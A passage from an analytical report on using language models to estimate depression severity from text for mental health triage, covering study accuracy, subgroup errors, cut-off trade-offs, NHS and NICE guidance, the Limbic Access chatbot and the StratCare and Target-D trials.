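|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 558 | 0.85 | 76% | 94% |
| 10 | 379 | 0.81 | 72% | 77% |
| 15 | 205 | 0.79 | 72% | 53% |
| 20 | 64 | 0.79 | 72% | 21% |

Each row has one figure for both sensitivity and specificity because Karlin and colleagues chose the cutoff where the two are equal. That cutoff is a different estimated score in each row, so the column can't show whether a detector with one fixed cutoff flags a larger share of severe cases than of moderate ones.

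The bottom row, which is the most relevant to finding severe depression, shows that the system would catch about 46 of the 64 severe cases but also flag about 170 other people. As with the earlier AUCs for severe depression, the AUC of 0.79 is less impressive than it looks, because a score that only separated severe cases from people without depression would reach 0.74.

Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that the system scored people in the severe band too low, and they attribute this to the small number of such people in the training data. Compression of the estimates toward the middle would probably have lowered those scores anyway, and the average error of 4.06 points is large enough to be consistent with that.

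Most of the calls were with mental health specialists, who would naturally talk about how the member was coping. The error was 4.40 points on the 110 test calls with other case managers, compared with 4.00 on the specialists' calls. This fits the idea that estimates are less accurate when the text is about other matters, but the 249 non-specialist calls in the tuning set showed no such gap.

*Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* tested models on open-ended video diaries, which 108 people recorded over two to three weeks without being asked any questions. The models' ratings correlated with self-reported depression at 0.45 from day to day and 0.61 when averaged across days. One short entry may describe only a minor event, such as a cancelled train. Collecting entries for a couple of weeks gives a fuller picture, but that is a long wait for someone who needs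 a decision today.

### Patients whose words understate their illness

Some severely depressed people barely speak because their thinking and movement slow down and every answer takes effort. A transcript may contain little more than "yes" and "I don't know", and it doesn't show the long pauses. A clinician in the room would see how ill they are, but a language model could miss symptoms they don't mention.

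None of the studies reports separate results for severely depressed patients who say little, but some offer indirect evidence. Of the eight symptom ratings in Lee and colleagues' study, only the one for slowed or restless movement had no significant correlation with participants' own answers. GPT-4o agreed less with psychiatrists when the notes were short. Lin's models, described earlier, were less likely to flag people who talked less, even when their PHQ-8 scores were the same.

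The format of the interview probably matters a great deal. Kebe and colleagues found slightly larger errors for patients with longer transcripts, so brevity didn't seem to be a problem when the interviewer worked through a scale. "Every night" is a useful answer when the interviewer has asked how often someone lies awake, but it means little in a conversation that never reaches sleep. Brevity may also be less of a problem in clinical notes, provided the clinician writes down that the patient sat motionless and answered in single words.

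Asking more questions is less likely to fix concealment. Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, had GPT-4o read sentences that 1,064 Korean psychiatric patients had completed, such as statements about themselves and their families. Its best accuracy was 81%, on the statements about themselves, but calling everyone depressed would have been right 76% of the time. Lho and colleagues looked closely at two depressed patients it had missed, one of whom had written defensively while the other had given superficial answers. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but one would expect such failures from a system that has only the patient's words.

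People sometimes hide their symptoms on a questionnaire but reveal them in conversation. Karlin and colleagues picked out 42 calls in which the system and the PHQ-8 differed by at least two severity bands. Therapists who didn't know either result listened to the calls, and their ratings agreed with the system twice as often as with the questionnaire. Some people may have played down their symptoms on the form, and others exaggerated them. But the therapists heard the same conversation that the system had analyzed, so someone who sounded cheerful could have misled both. The calls were also the most extreme disagreements, so they provide little evidence about ordinary ones.

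Some patients with depression complain of tiredness, pain or a poor appetite and never mention sadness. A model can score these symptoms accurately when someone asks about them, as the low error for appetite in the inpatient interviews shows, but deciding whether they are due to depression is harder. In Lee and colleagues' regression, depressed mood and a negative tone had the strongest links with the estimated score, while appetite had no significant link. A person who reported only physical complaints in a neutral tone would probably get a low estimate.

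Older adults are more likely to present with physical complaints, according to Karlin and colleagues, yet the system had its lowest error, 3.62 points, among people aged 65 and over. This is reassuring about its accuracy in that age group, but the study didn't examine physical complaints separately, so it doesn't show how the system handles them.

Language and dialect can affect both the transcript and the estimate. Weber and colleagues had to correct automatic transcripts of Swiss German by hand, and Lee and colleagues transcribed the E-DAIC interviews again because the supplied versions contained so many errors. Omitting a "not" can turn a patient's denial of a symptom into a report of one, so a clinic that relied on automatic transcription would need to know the software's error rate for each group of speakers.

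The best-known finding on group differences predates the current models. In 2024, Rai and colleagues reported that depression estimates from Facebook posts correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.39 for White users but only 0.13 for Black users. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores among White users and under 2% among Black users. A ranking of Black users by severity based on these estimates would have been close to random.

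Li and colleagues found no such gap with GPT-4o. Its kappa with the psychiatrists was 0.83 for 27 non-White patients and 0.86 for 50 White patients. But the model read what psychiatrists had written, not the patients' own speech, so a difficulty with dialect would hardly have shown up. Agreement could also still have been high if the psychiatrists had described Black and White patients differently, because all three raters read the same descriptions.

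Karlin and colleagues did analyze people's own speech, but had no data on race or ethnicity. They grouped members by the social vulnerability of their neighbourhood, based on measures such as poverty, unemployment and crowded housing. In the test calls, the average error rose steadily from 3.83 points in the least vulnerable group to 4.57 in the most vulnerable. The most vulnerable test group had only 51 people, but the tuning calls showed a similar rise, from 3.76 to 4.24, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

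The same study reports an AUC of 0.81 at a cut-off of 10 for every subgroup of the test calls by age, sex, neighbourhood and type of call. Groups of 51 to 561 people would almost never produce identical figures, so the overall result was probably repeated for each group. The errors are therefore a better guide to differences between subgroups, and they suggest that the system was less accurate for people in the poorest and most crowded neighbourhoods.

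## Severity, urgency and the cut-off for priority care

Even a perfectly accurate severity estimate would measure only how ill someone is. To decide whom to see first, a service also needs to know how urgent each case is, meaning how much harm waiting could cause.

### Three patients

Suppose three people contact the same service on a Monday morning, and a language model estimates all three PHQ-9 scores exactly right.

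The first is a man who scores 12, in the moderate band. He sleeps badly and has lost interest in most things, though he still goes to work. He has also decided how and when he would kill himself. The second is a woman who scores 22. She has been about that ill for four months, her psychiatrist changed her medication two weeks ago, and she lives with a sister who checks on her. She has no thoughts of suicide. The third is a student who scores 7. He sleeps three hours a night and can't sit still or concentrate, but he isn't sad and has more energy than ever. For the past few days he has believed that newsreaders are sending him messages.

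Many urgent mental health services in England use the *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* (Sands, Elsom and colleagues, 2016) to decide how soon someone needs to see a clinician face to face. The table compares its response times with a queue ordered by score.

| | PHQ-9 | Place in a queue ordered by score | Response time on the triage scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a suicide plan | 12 | Second | Within 4 hours |
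| Woman already in treatment | 22 | First | Within 4 weeks |
| Student with new delusions | 7 | Third | Within 24 or 72 hours |

How soon a student should get a response depends on how fast they are getting worse. The scale sets a response time of 24 hours for rapidly increasing symptoms of psychosis and 72 hours for early symptoms.

With her high score, the woman may well need more treatment than the man, and for longer. But the score is more useful for deciding how much care she needs than how soon she needs it.

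### What the total leaves out

The ninth question on the PHQ-9 asks how often the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. It adds at most 3 points to the total and doesn't cover plans or intent. Two people can both score 12 even if one answered "not at all" to that question and the other answered "nearly every day", so an estimate of the total can't distinguish them. The PHQ-8 omits this question.

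An alert based on the ninth question alone would flag too many people to be much use. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, 60.6% of the chatbot users answered above "not at all". No service could see three-fifths of its applicants the same day, so someone has to ask about plans and intent.

The PHQ-9 has no questions about delusions, hallucinations or unusually high mood. The student's 7 points came from restlessness, poor concentration and lack of sleep, which also occur in depression. England's national guideline, NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022), recommends that clinicians discuss any history of elevated mood, because the depression may be part of bipolar disorder. It also recommends offering a specialist referral to people who have depression with psychotic symptoms.

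Loss of function hardly affects the score either. The questionnaire has an extra question about how difficult the symptoms make everyday life, but the answer doesn't count toward the total. Someone who has stopped eating gets at most 3 points for appetite, yet NICE gives not eating or drinking as an example of life-threatening depression, which may require electroconvulsive therapy for a rapid response.

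How urgently a patient needs care can also depend on the support around them. On the triage scale, a patient at moderate risk of harm who has good support can wait up to four weeks. A patient in high distress needs a response within 24 hours, especially if no capable person is there to help.

A single total score doesn't show whether someone is getting better or worse. A score of 14 is an improvement for someone who scored 22 last month, but a worrying rise for someone who scored 5. NHS Digital's *Recording referral-based activity*, which defines the urgency categories for crisis services in England, lists a "rapidly worsening mental state" as one reason to see someone within four hours.

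### Why a score can't replace a safety assessment

A clinician could use a severity estimate as a rough guide to suicide risk, since suicidal thoughts are more common in severe depression. But a low estimate could falsely reassure the clinician.

According to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. One reason people with these ratings still die by suicide is that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. The guidance tells practitioners to stop sorting people into low, medium and high risk, and instead to talk with each person about what makes them more or less safe and write a safety plan together.

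The ratings may still have distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, even though four in five of the patients who died had been rated low or no risk. If staff had given that rating to 95% of all patients, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their risk would be nearly five times that of the low-rated group. But most of the deaths would still be in the low-rated group, so a low rating would be a poor reason to make someone wait.

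A low answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, does not rule out a risk of suicide. In *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide*, a study of US veterans, 71.6% of the suicides were among patients who had answered "not at all". An earlier study of 84,418 outpatients had linked higher answers to a higher risk of suicide.

NICE's self-harm guideline also tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE's review included very little evidence and drew conclusions that were too definite. Their objection concerns tools designed to predict self-harm or suicide, so it gives little support to using a PHQ-8 estimate for that purpose.

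### How services use severity

NICE splits new episodes of depression into "less severe" and "more severe", divided at a PHQ-9 score of 16. It introduced this split in 2022 to fit the treatment evidence and to make the groups easier to use in practice. The guideline's *Update information* lists only minor amendments up to December 2025, none of them to the severity groups.

The new names don't fit the PHQ-9's own bands very well. NICE describes less severe depression as "subthreshold and mild", but the group includes everyone in the PHQ-9's moderate band (10–14). The cut-off also splits the moderately severe band, so a score of 15 counts as less severe depression and a score of 16 as more severe. The chatbot study's average error was about 4 points, so its model would often put people with scores near 16 in the wrong group.

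The severity group helps decide which treatments a person is offered. In stepped care, people usually start with the least intensive treatment likely to help, such as guided self-help, and move up if it doesn't work. In matched care, they go straight to the level that suits them. NICE's matched care chart has four levels:

1. Everyone with known or suspected depression gets an assessment, information and monitoring.
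2. People with less severe depression can have psychological treatment or medication.
3. People with more severe depression, or whose less severe depression has barely responded to treatment, can also combine the two.
4. People with chronic or psychotic depression, or with depression and a personality disorder, may also need a crisis team or a hospital bed.

Past treatment and the person's preferences matter as well as severity. NICE bases urgent referral on immediate danger to the person or others, whatever the score. It suggests crisis teams for people with more severe depression who are also at significant risk, for example of suicide or self-neglect.

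Waiting-time targets follow urgency too. NHS England's *Mental health clinically-led review of standards* (2022) proposes limits of four hours for very urgent referrals to crisis services, 24 hours for urgent ones and four weeks for non-urgent community care. Some consultation respondents wanted the flexibility to see certain patients sooner than four weeks, depending on clinical need. A severity estimate is most likely to be useful for prioritising patients within this non-urgent group.

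Australia's Initial Assessment and Referral Decision Support Tool (IAR-DST) covers much of what a total score omits. It has eight domains: symptoms and distress, harm, functioning, other conditions, past treatment, stress at home or in society, support from family and others, and motivation. The ratings lead to one of five levels of care, from self-management to acute and specialist services. These levels describe how intensive the care should be, but they don't directly set a waiting time.

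Dann, Vatter and Maguire (2025) evaluated the tool for the Australian government in *Initial Assessment and Referral Decision Support Tool (IAR-DST) Validity Study*. Practitioners chose the level that the tool recommended in 89% of 44,658 assessments, but they could see the recommendation before deciding, and many may simply have accepted it. They moved almost half of the Level 1 recommendations and more than a quarter of the Level 2 recommendations to a higher level. Dann and colleagues suspect that some did so because their area had no suitable low-intensity service.

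The level of care was only weakly related to scores on the K10+, a distress questionnaire. About half of the people at Level 1 reported high or very high distress. This could be due to a weakness in the tool or the questionnaire, or to the level of care also depending on the other seven domains.

The ratings also depended on the rater, with a clinician consistently choosing higher levels than an intake officer without clinical training for the same 100 people. Raters agreed more about harm than about stress, support or motivation. Most of the 94 clinicians who answered a survey disliked the tool, while 91% of the people interviewed felt that its questions covered all their support needs. A broad assessment is therefore possible, but it takes time and judgement.

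### A cut-off for 1,000 self-referrals

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000 self-referrals a month: 50 people with minimal depression, 200 with mild, 300 with moderate, 250 with moderately severe and 200 with severe depression. Staff first ask everyone about suicide, psychosis and other immediate dangers, and pass on anyone who needs urgent help. For simplicity, we assume this doesn't change the numbers.

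The service then uses a language model to decide who gets a priority review, meaning an appointment with a clinician within a week. Everyone else joins the routine list. The model has the same error rates in each severity band as the one that estimated PHQ-9 scores from chatbot conversations. That model gave an estimate of 20 or more to 51 of 127 severe cases, 24 of 120 moderately severe ones and 9 of 92 moderate ones, and to nobody below the moderate band. At those rates, the service's model would give such an estimate to about 80 of its 200 severe cases, plus 50 moderately severe and 29 moderate ones.

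The table repeats the calculation for two lower cut-offs. Under-triage here means a severe case goes on the routine list, and over-triage means anyone else gets priority.

| Estimated score needed for priority | Severe cases reached | Severe cases missed | Other people given priority | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 80 | 120 | 79 | 60% | 10% |
| 15 or more | 169 | 31 | 287 | 16% | 36% |
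| 10 or more | 197 | 3 | 592 | 2% | 74% |

With a cut-off of 20, the service would miss most of the severe cases, because the model's estimates are compressed toward the middle of the scale. Lowering the cut-off to 15 would give priority to about 88 more severe cases, but also to 208 more people without severe depression, or about 2.4 for each additional severe case. Lowering it from 15 to 10 would be much less efficient, adding nearly 11 people without severe depression for each additional severe case.

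Some of these extra reviews are still useful. With a cut-off of 15, the 287 others include about 163 people with moderately severe depression, 104 with moderate depression and 20 with mild or minimal symptoms. If the service wanted to see everyone with a true score of 15 or more quickly, lowering the cut-off from 20 to 15 would reach about 201 more of them and add 95 needless reviews, or about one for every two people reached. The service therefore has to decide who should get priority before it can judge a cut-off.

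These figures don't measure safety. If staff failed to learn that the man who scores 12 has a suicide plan, putting him on the routine list would count as a correct decision in the table.

### Weighing a miss against a needless review

*The impact of referral letter quality on timely access*, a study of triage in specialist mental health care, notes that underestimating urgency can lead to self-harm, suicide or a worse outlook, while overestimating it wastes scarce resources. To compare cut-offs, a service has to decide how bad underestimating urgency is relative to overestimating it.

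Let M be the harm of leaving one severely depressed person on the routine list, and R the cost of one needless priority review. The total cost of a cut-off is

M × severe cases missed + R × other people given priority

Lowering the cut-off from 20 to 15 avoids 88 misses and adds 208 needless reviews. It lowers the total cost if 88M is greater than 208R, or

M/R > 208/88 ≈ 2.4

So the service should prefer a cut-off of 15 over 20 if it considers a miss more than 2.4 times as bad as a needless review. It should lower the cut-off further, to 10, only if the ratio is above 10.8. The next table gives the total harm for three values of this ratio (M/R), with R set to 1.

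| M/R | Cut-off of 20 | Cut-off of 15 | Cut-off of 10 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 319 | 350 | 598 | 20 |
| 5 | 678 | 445 | 608 | 15 |
| 20 | 2,473 | 917 | 655 | 10 |

The same reasoning works for one person. If p is the chance that someone is severely depressed, leaving them on the routine list has an expected cost of pM, and giving them priority has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Priority is the better choice when

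p > R/(M + R)

If a miss is five times as bad as a needless review, anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of severe depression should get priority. In this example, the chance is 50% for people with an estimate of 20 or more, 30% for estimates of 15 to 19, and about 9% for estimates of 10 to 14. The first two groups qualify, so 15 is again the best of the three cut-offs.

The model can't supply M/R, which is a judgement about harm and money that patients and clinicians should have a say in. M/R also depends on the service's routine wait. If that wait is four weeks, a missed person waits about three weeks longer than they would for a priority review. If it is six months, they wait nearly six months longer, so M is much larger and the cut-off should probably be lower.

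### When there aren't enough appointments

The cost rule assumes that the service can see everyone above the cut-off. Suppose M/R is 5, which favours a cut-off of 15, and the service has only 160 priority appointments a month. That cut-off would send it 456 people.

If the service saw those people in the order they applied, only about 37% of its appointments would go to severe cases. It would reach about 59 of them, instead of 80 with the cut-off at 20. Each appointment given to someone with an estimate of 15 to 19, who has a 30% chance of being severely depressed, would leave one fewer for someone with an estimate of 20 or more, who has a 50% chance. Lowering the cut-off without adding appointments would therefore leave more severe cases waiting.

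With a fixed number of appointments, the best approach is to start with the highest estimates and work down until the appointments run out. The cut-off is the last estimate reached, and M/R no longer affects it. With 300 appointments, the service could see all 160 people with estimates of 20 or more and 140 of those with estimates of 15 to 19. That would reach about 122 severe cases, or more if the model ranks people within the second group better than chance.

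M/R still matters for deciding whether to pay for more appointments. For estimates between 15 and 19, reaching one additional severe case takes about 3.4 extra appointments. A manager can weigh that against the cost of clinicians' time or what the same money would do for the routine list.

Ignoring the limit would also slow down priority care. With 300 appointments and 456 priority cases a month, the backlog would grow by 156 each month. After three months, a new priority patient would wait about a month and a half, which is longer than the proposed four-week limit for non-urgent care.

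### Why the rates may not carry over

The chatbot study tested 422 people, so the error rates are uncertain even for its own users. The 95% interval for the share of severe cases with an estimate of 20 or more is 32% to 49%, so a cut-off of 20 would reach between 64 and 98 of the 200 severe cases. The figure of 2.4 extra reviews could plausibly be between about 1.8 and 3.1.

The mix of patients affects the choice of cut-off even if the error rates stay the same. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had severe depression and the other 150 had mild depression, lowering the cut-off from 20 to 15 would reach 22 more severe cases. Each would require about 10 extra reviews instead of 2.4. A service with few severe cases would therefore need to consider a missed case more than ten times as bad as a needless review to justify the lower cut-off.

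In practice, the error rates would probably change too, because they depend on where people fall within each band (the spectrum effect). A group of mild cases in which most people score 9 will get more high estimates than one in which most score 5.

The text would probably be shorter, too. The chatbot users had exchanged at least 10 messages over a week, and half had exchanged 80 or more, whereas someone who refers themselves for treatment might write three sentences on a form. With so little text, a model trained on such forms would probably give estimates even closer to the average, and few would reach 20.

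A service could measure its own rates by giving every applicant the PHQ-9 for a few months and running the model without acting on its estimates. The service would need the most people in the severe band, because both the number of misses and the value of a lower cut-off depend on the results for that band.

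## Arguments for and against severity estimates in triage

The case for sorting people by an estimated severity score rests on five premises:

1. People wait without an assessment, and an estimate would tell staff something that a short questionnaire doesn't.
2. The estimate is accurate enough for the people on that particular list.
3. Allocating care by severity or predicted need improves people's outcomes.
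4. The right action follows once the estimate is available.
5. People have agreed to the rating, and nobody will use it against them.

A service that lets the estimate decide who waits needs all five to hold, while less ambitious uses can do with fewer.

### Asking people or estimating from their words

Many people wait without having been assessed. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) reports that 9% of patients in NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, waited more than six weeks for an assessment in 2021–22. Referrals to specialist teams can also be passed back and forth between services, which leaves people on a "hidden" waiting list, according to *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (Smith, Hamer-Hunt and colleagues, 2026).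 While they wait, staff may have little more than a referral letter, which a language model could read in seconds.

However, much of the waiting happens after the assessment. In the nine services that Rollwage and colleagues studied, patients who came by the usual routes waited an average of 17 days for an assessment, and those who had treatment started it 81 days after referral. Roughly four-fifths of the wait for treatment therefore came after a clinician had assessed them, when a severity estimate could add little unless their condition had changed.

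Even before the assessment, a service can send people the PHQ-9, which produces the score that most of these models estimate. The PHQ-9's reliability of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of 0.91 with a person's true severity. The model in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* had a correlation of 0.67 with PHQ-9 scores. Dividing by 0.91 to allow for errors in the questionnaire gives a correlation with true severity of about 0.74.

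A clinic can also combine the PHQ-9 with the model's severity estimate. A measure that has a correlation of R with true severity has a signal-to-noise ratio of R²/(1 − R²), and these ratios add when the measures' errors are unrelated. The ratio is 4.56 for the PHQ-9 and 1.21 for the estimate. Their sum, 5.77, corresponds to a correlation of √(5.77/6.77), or 0.92.

| What staff have | Correlation with true severity |
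|---|---|
| The model's estimate | 0.74 |
| One PHQ-9 | 0.91 |
| One PHQ-9 and the estimate | 0.92 |
| Two PHQ-9s | 0.95 |

By this calculation, the model's estimate adds almost nothing once someone has filled in the questionnaire, and filling it in a second time would add more. But the comparison favours the questionnaire, because it defines "true severity" as a person's long-run average score on that same questionnaire. Someone who plays down their symptoms every time would still appear well. In Karlin and colleagues' study, when the model and the questionnaire strongly disagreed, therapists sided with the model more often, so an estimate may be useful as a prompt to ask about symptoms again.

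A better reason to use an estimate is that some people never fill in the form. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access*, staff contacted 294 people on the waiting list of a Canadian psychiatric clinic, and only 101 completed the AI-assisted triage module. Some had moved away, some declined care or the study, and 30 activated an account but didn't finish. A model could have estimated severity for many of the other 193 from documents already on file.

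The model's accuracy is also hardest to check for these people, because without a questionnaire or an interview there is no reference label, and people who don't reply may differ from those who do. The first premise therefore holds best for a group that most studies leave out.

### Limbic Access in NHS Talking Therapies

Limbic Access, a chatbot made by the London company Limbic, is the most widely used example in England, and it gets its severity scores from questionnaires. About 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services used it in 2025, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). People refer themselves through the chatbot on a service's website. It checks that they are eligible and takes their contact details, then offers the PHQ-9, questionnaires on anxiety and daily functioning, and space to describe the problem. About 97% of the people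 in Rollwage and colleagues' study answered these clinical questions.

The tool uses machine learning to predict which disorder someone probably has and to choose further questionnaires, for example on panic or social anxiety. The clinician sees a likely main problem, a second one, the questionnaire scores and a risk level. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chatbot directs people who report suicidal intent to emergency services and alerts the service. In a company announcement, *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, Carrington (2023) puts the accuracy of the tool's predictions at 93%. That figure is for predicting which disorder a person has, so it is no evidence of how well software can judge severity from language.

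Everyturn Mental Health, which ran the nine services, used the PHQ-9 scores and any risk factors to set the length of each person's assessment, with longer appointments for people with severe or complex problems. Rollwage and colleagues compared 21,568 people who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by phone, web form, family doctor or other routes.

| | Other routes | Limbic Access |
|---|---|---|
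| Length of assessment | 54.4 minutes | 41.6 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 17.4 days | 15.2 days |
| Wait for treatment | 80.6 days | 75.6 days |
| Dropped out | 26.7% | 21.9% |
| Moved to another level of treatment | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 27.4% | 58.0% |

The study did not assign people to a route at random, and those who chose the chatbot were somewhat less ill. The analysis adjusted for the level of treatment people received, but it could not adjust for age, background or motivation because these data were missing for the comparison group.

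Rollwage and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to clinicians having clinical information before the assessment, but in their own data, this doesn't seem to explain most of the difference in recovery. Among people who used the chatbot but skipped some or all of the clinical questions, 46.9% recovered, compared with 27.4% of people from other routes. Only 153 of the people who skipped questions finished treatment, so their true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 55%, but even the low end is well above 27.4%. The most likely explanation is that people who refer themselves through a chatbot differ from those who don't. However, Rollwage and colleagues also cite a separate study in which recovery rates rose in services that adopted the tool compared with matched services that didn't, and patients' choice of route can't easily explain that result.

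The other gains are easier to believe, but they have simple explanations. People who answered all the questions could book their own assessment immediately, which probably shortened the wait. Assessments were shorter partly because clinicians no longer went through the questionnaires. NICE expects services to use the time saved for better conversations, so the tool wouldn't free up more appointments.

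Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the product. Some of the researchers behind the 64,862-patient study developed and sell Limbic Access. Mircea and colleagues, also affiliated with the company, surveyed 131 clinicians, who reported higher wellbeing and less mental effort when they had the chatbot's report. The survey didn't test whether the report improved their decisions. NICE noted that most of the information on Limbic Access and a similar tool, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, came from the companies or from papers written mostly by people affiliated with them. NICE allowed services to use both tools for three years while the companies collect more evidence.

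### Accuracy for the people on the list

The second premise is harder to establish for a language model than for a questionnaire. As earlier sections showed, estimates tend to be too low for severely depressed people, and errors can vary with neighbourhood and race. An average over the test sample can hide both problems. Random errors move people both up and down a waiting list, but if a model consistently underestimates severity in one group, people in that group wait longer. A precise estimate of sensitivity would therefore require 138 severe cases from each group.

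Some people are also unlikely to appear in the test sample. Experts told NICE that people with low motivation may abandon a digital referral, that chatbots may misunderstand people whose first language isn't English, and that people experiencing domestic violence may avoid digital services for fear of exposure. NICE also cites a 2024 study by Habicht and colleagues in which Limbic Access increased referrals from ethnic minority groups. That is encouraging for access, but a tool can increase referrals from a group and still rate its members less accurately.

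How someone writes can also affect a model's triage recommendations. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared language models with physicians on general medical triage, found that even strong models recommended unnecessary care, missed needed care, and changed their recommendations when clinically irrelevant parts of a patient's text changed. On a waiting list, two equally ill people could be seen weeks apart because they write differently.

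Supporters can reply that the current system is also inaccurate. A service that sees people in order of arrival ignores severity. In the earlier example of 1,000 self-referrals, offering 160 appointments in order of arrival would reach about 32 of the 200 severely depressed people. Offering those appointments to the people with the highest severity estimates would reach about 80, even though the model's estimates are too low for most severe cases.

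This is a good argument against first come, first served, but it assumes that the model works as well on the new list as it did on the chatbot users on whom its error rates were measured. It also leaves out the PHQ-9, which could more accurately rank everyone on the list who completes the questionnaire. The second premise is plausible if a service has tested the model on its own applicants, but unsupported if it relies on published figures.

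### Whether matching care to need helps

Even a perfect severity estimate is useful in triage only if sorting people by severity improves their health. Two randomised trials provide evidence on this, though both tested tools based on patients' questionnaire answers rather than language models.

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports the StratCare trial, which randomised 30 clinicians in four Talking Therapies services in northern England. The clinicians then assessed 951 patients. In the comparison group, they followed the usual stepped care, in which most people start with brief guided self-help. In the other group, an algorithm predicted each patient's chance of recovery from scores for depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality traits, along with employment and ethnicity. It classed patients with a poor outlook as "complex"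 cases and recommended full psychotherapy for them straight away. Clinicians in both groups could send people with certain disorders, such as post-traumatic stress, directly to psychotherapy.

*Matching depression management to severity prognosis in primary care* (Fletcher, Chondros and colleagues, 2021) describes the Target-D trial, which recruited 1,868 people with depressive symptoms from family doctors' waiting rooms in Melbourne. A tool predicted how severe each person's symptoms would be in three months. In the intervention group, the trial offered online self-help to people with mild predicted symptoms, online cognitive behavioural therapy to those with moderate ones, and up to eight contacts with a nurse to those with severe ones. The comparison group received usual care and a phone call about taking part in research.

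| | StratCare | Target-D |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Recovery from depression by the last session | PHQ-9 score after three months |
| Overall result | 52.3% recovered, against 45.1% | 0.88 points lower (95% interval 0.31 to 1.45) |
| People with the worst outlook | 39.4% recovered, against 33.8% | 1.98 points lower (4.00 lower to 0.04 higher) |
| Later result | Not measured | 0.59 points lower after 12 months (1.18 lower to 0.01 higher) |

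In StratCare, about one more person recovered for every 14 treated, at an extra cost of roughly £105 per patient. Recovery meant a PHQ-9 score below 10 after an improvement of at least 6 points. The difference was statistically significant only among patients who were not classed as complex cases, although Delgadillo and colleagues had expected the complex cases to account for the benefit. The complex group was small, and its result was close enough to the other patients' result that the trial can't show whether the approach works less well for people with the worst outlook.

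The algorithm's group may have benefited because more of its patients got psychotherapy (57%, compared with 29% in the comparison group), which is a simpler explanation than good matching. Delgadillo and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and the published counts support it, since at least 30% of the algorithm group's non-complex patients must have gone straight to psychotherapy, compared with at most 26% in stepped care. Giving the same number of extra psychotherapy places to people chosen at random might have produced some of the benefit.

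Target-D's result is even harder to attribute to matching. Only 5 of the 679 people offered the self-help programme completed even one module, but that group's depression scores were 0.62 points lower than those of similar people in the comparison group. The programme can't have helped people who didn't use it, though feedback on their symptoms and setting priorities may have helped a little. The result could also be biased, because people knew which group they were in and fewer of those offered the intervention answered the three-month questionnaire (64% against 71%).

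The nurse contacts are more promising. Of the 111 people offered them, 64 attended at least one and 30 attended all eight. A reduction of 2 points would matter, but the interval just includes no effect, and the difference had disappeared by 12 months. The comparison group had no access to the study nurses, so the trial also can't separate the value of a nurse from the value of choosing the right people to see one.

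Together, the trials give modest support to the idea that predicting need can improve care. They provide much less evidence about managing queues, because both tools were used to choose people's treatment, whereas triage also determines how soon they get it. In StratCare, the extra psychotherapy places had longer waiting lists than self-help. The services in that trial also sent people with psychosis, bipolar disorder or acute suicidal risk elsewhere, so the algorithm was not tested on the most urgent cases.

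As of early December 2026, no published prospective trial appears to have used a language model's severity estimate to decide who with depression was seen first. *Improving the time-efficiency of initial mental health assessment (triaging)* (Fernando, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a related idea, an online assessment tool followed by a clinical interview by phone, but the aim was to save time. Other studies, such as *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), used written descriptions of invented patients. Such tests can reveal dangerous advice without putting anyone at risk, but they can't show whether using a model for triage makes a waiting list safer.

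### From an estimate to an action

A severity estimate affects a patient's care only when someone acts on it. In most proposals that person is a clinician, who is expected to notice when the software is wrong.

StratCare shows how strongly a recommendation can influence decisions. Clinicians who saw the algorithm's advice chose the treatment it recommended for 90% of patients, compared with 63% for clinicians who didn't see it. The trial had trained them to discuss the advice with patients and intended them to follow it, so the difference doesn't prove that they relied on it too much. But nobody measured whether the remaining 10% were the cases in which the advice was wrong.

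In the earlier example, a severity cut-off of 20 left 120 severely depressed people on the routine list. If staff overrode one decision in ten regardless of whether it was right, they would move about 12 of these people off the list. To catch most of the 120, staff would have to override the model's wrong decisions much more often than its correct ones.

A few of the 16 patients and carers in Smith and colleagues' focus group had a similar worry about CHRONOSIG, a research project that uses machine learning on health records to suggest where to refer people with depression that is difficult to treat. They feared that clinicians would rely on the tool and meet patients less. Most comments were positive, especially about shorter waits, but all the participants wanted the tool to be part of a consultation rather than a substitute for one. Experts advising NICE warned that software can steer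 a diagnosis by choosing which information to show a clinician, even if it makes no recommendation.

A service can reduce the risk by asking clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the estimate. It can also show them the patient's words that support the score, as in Chen's symptom counts. Both steps take time, which services often buy the software to save.

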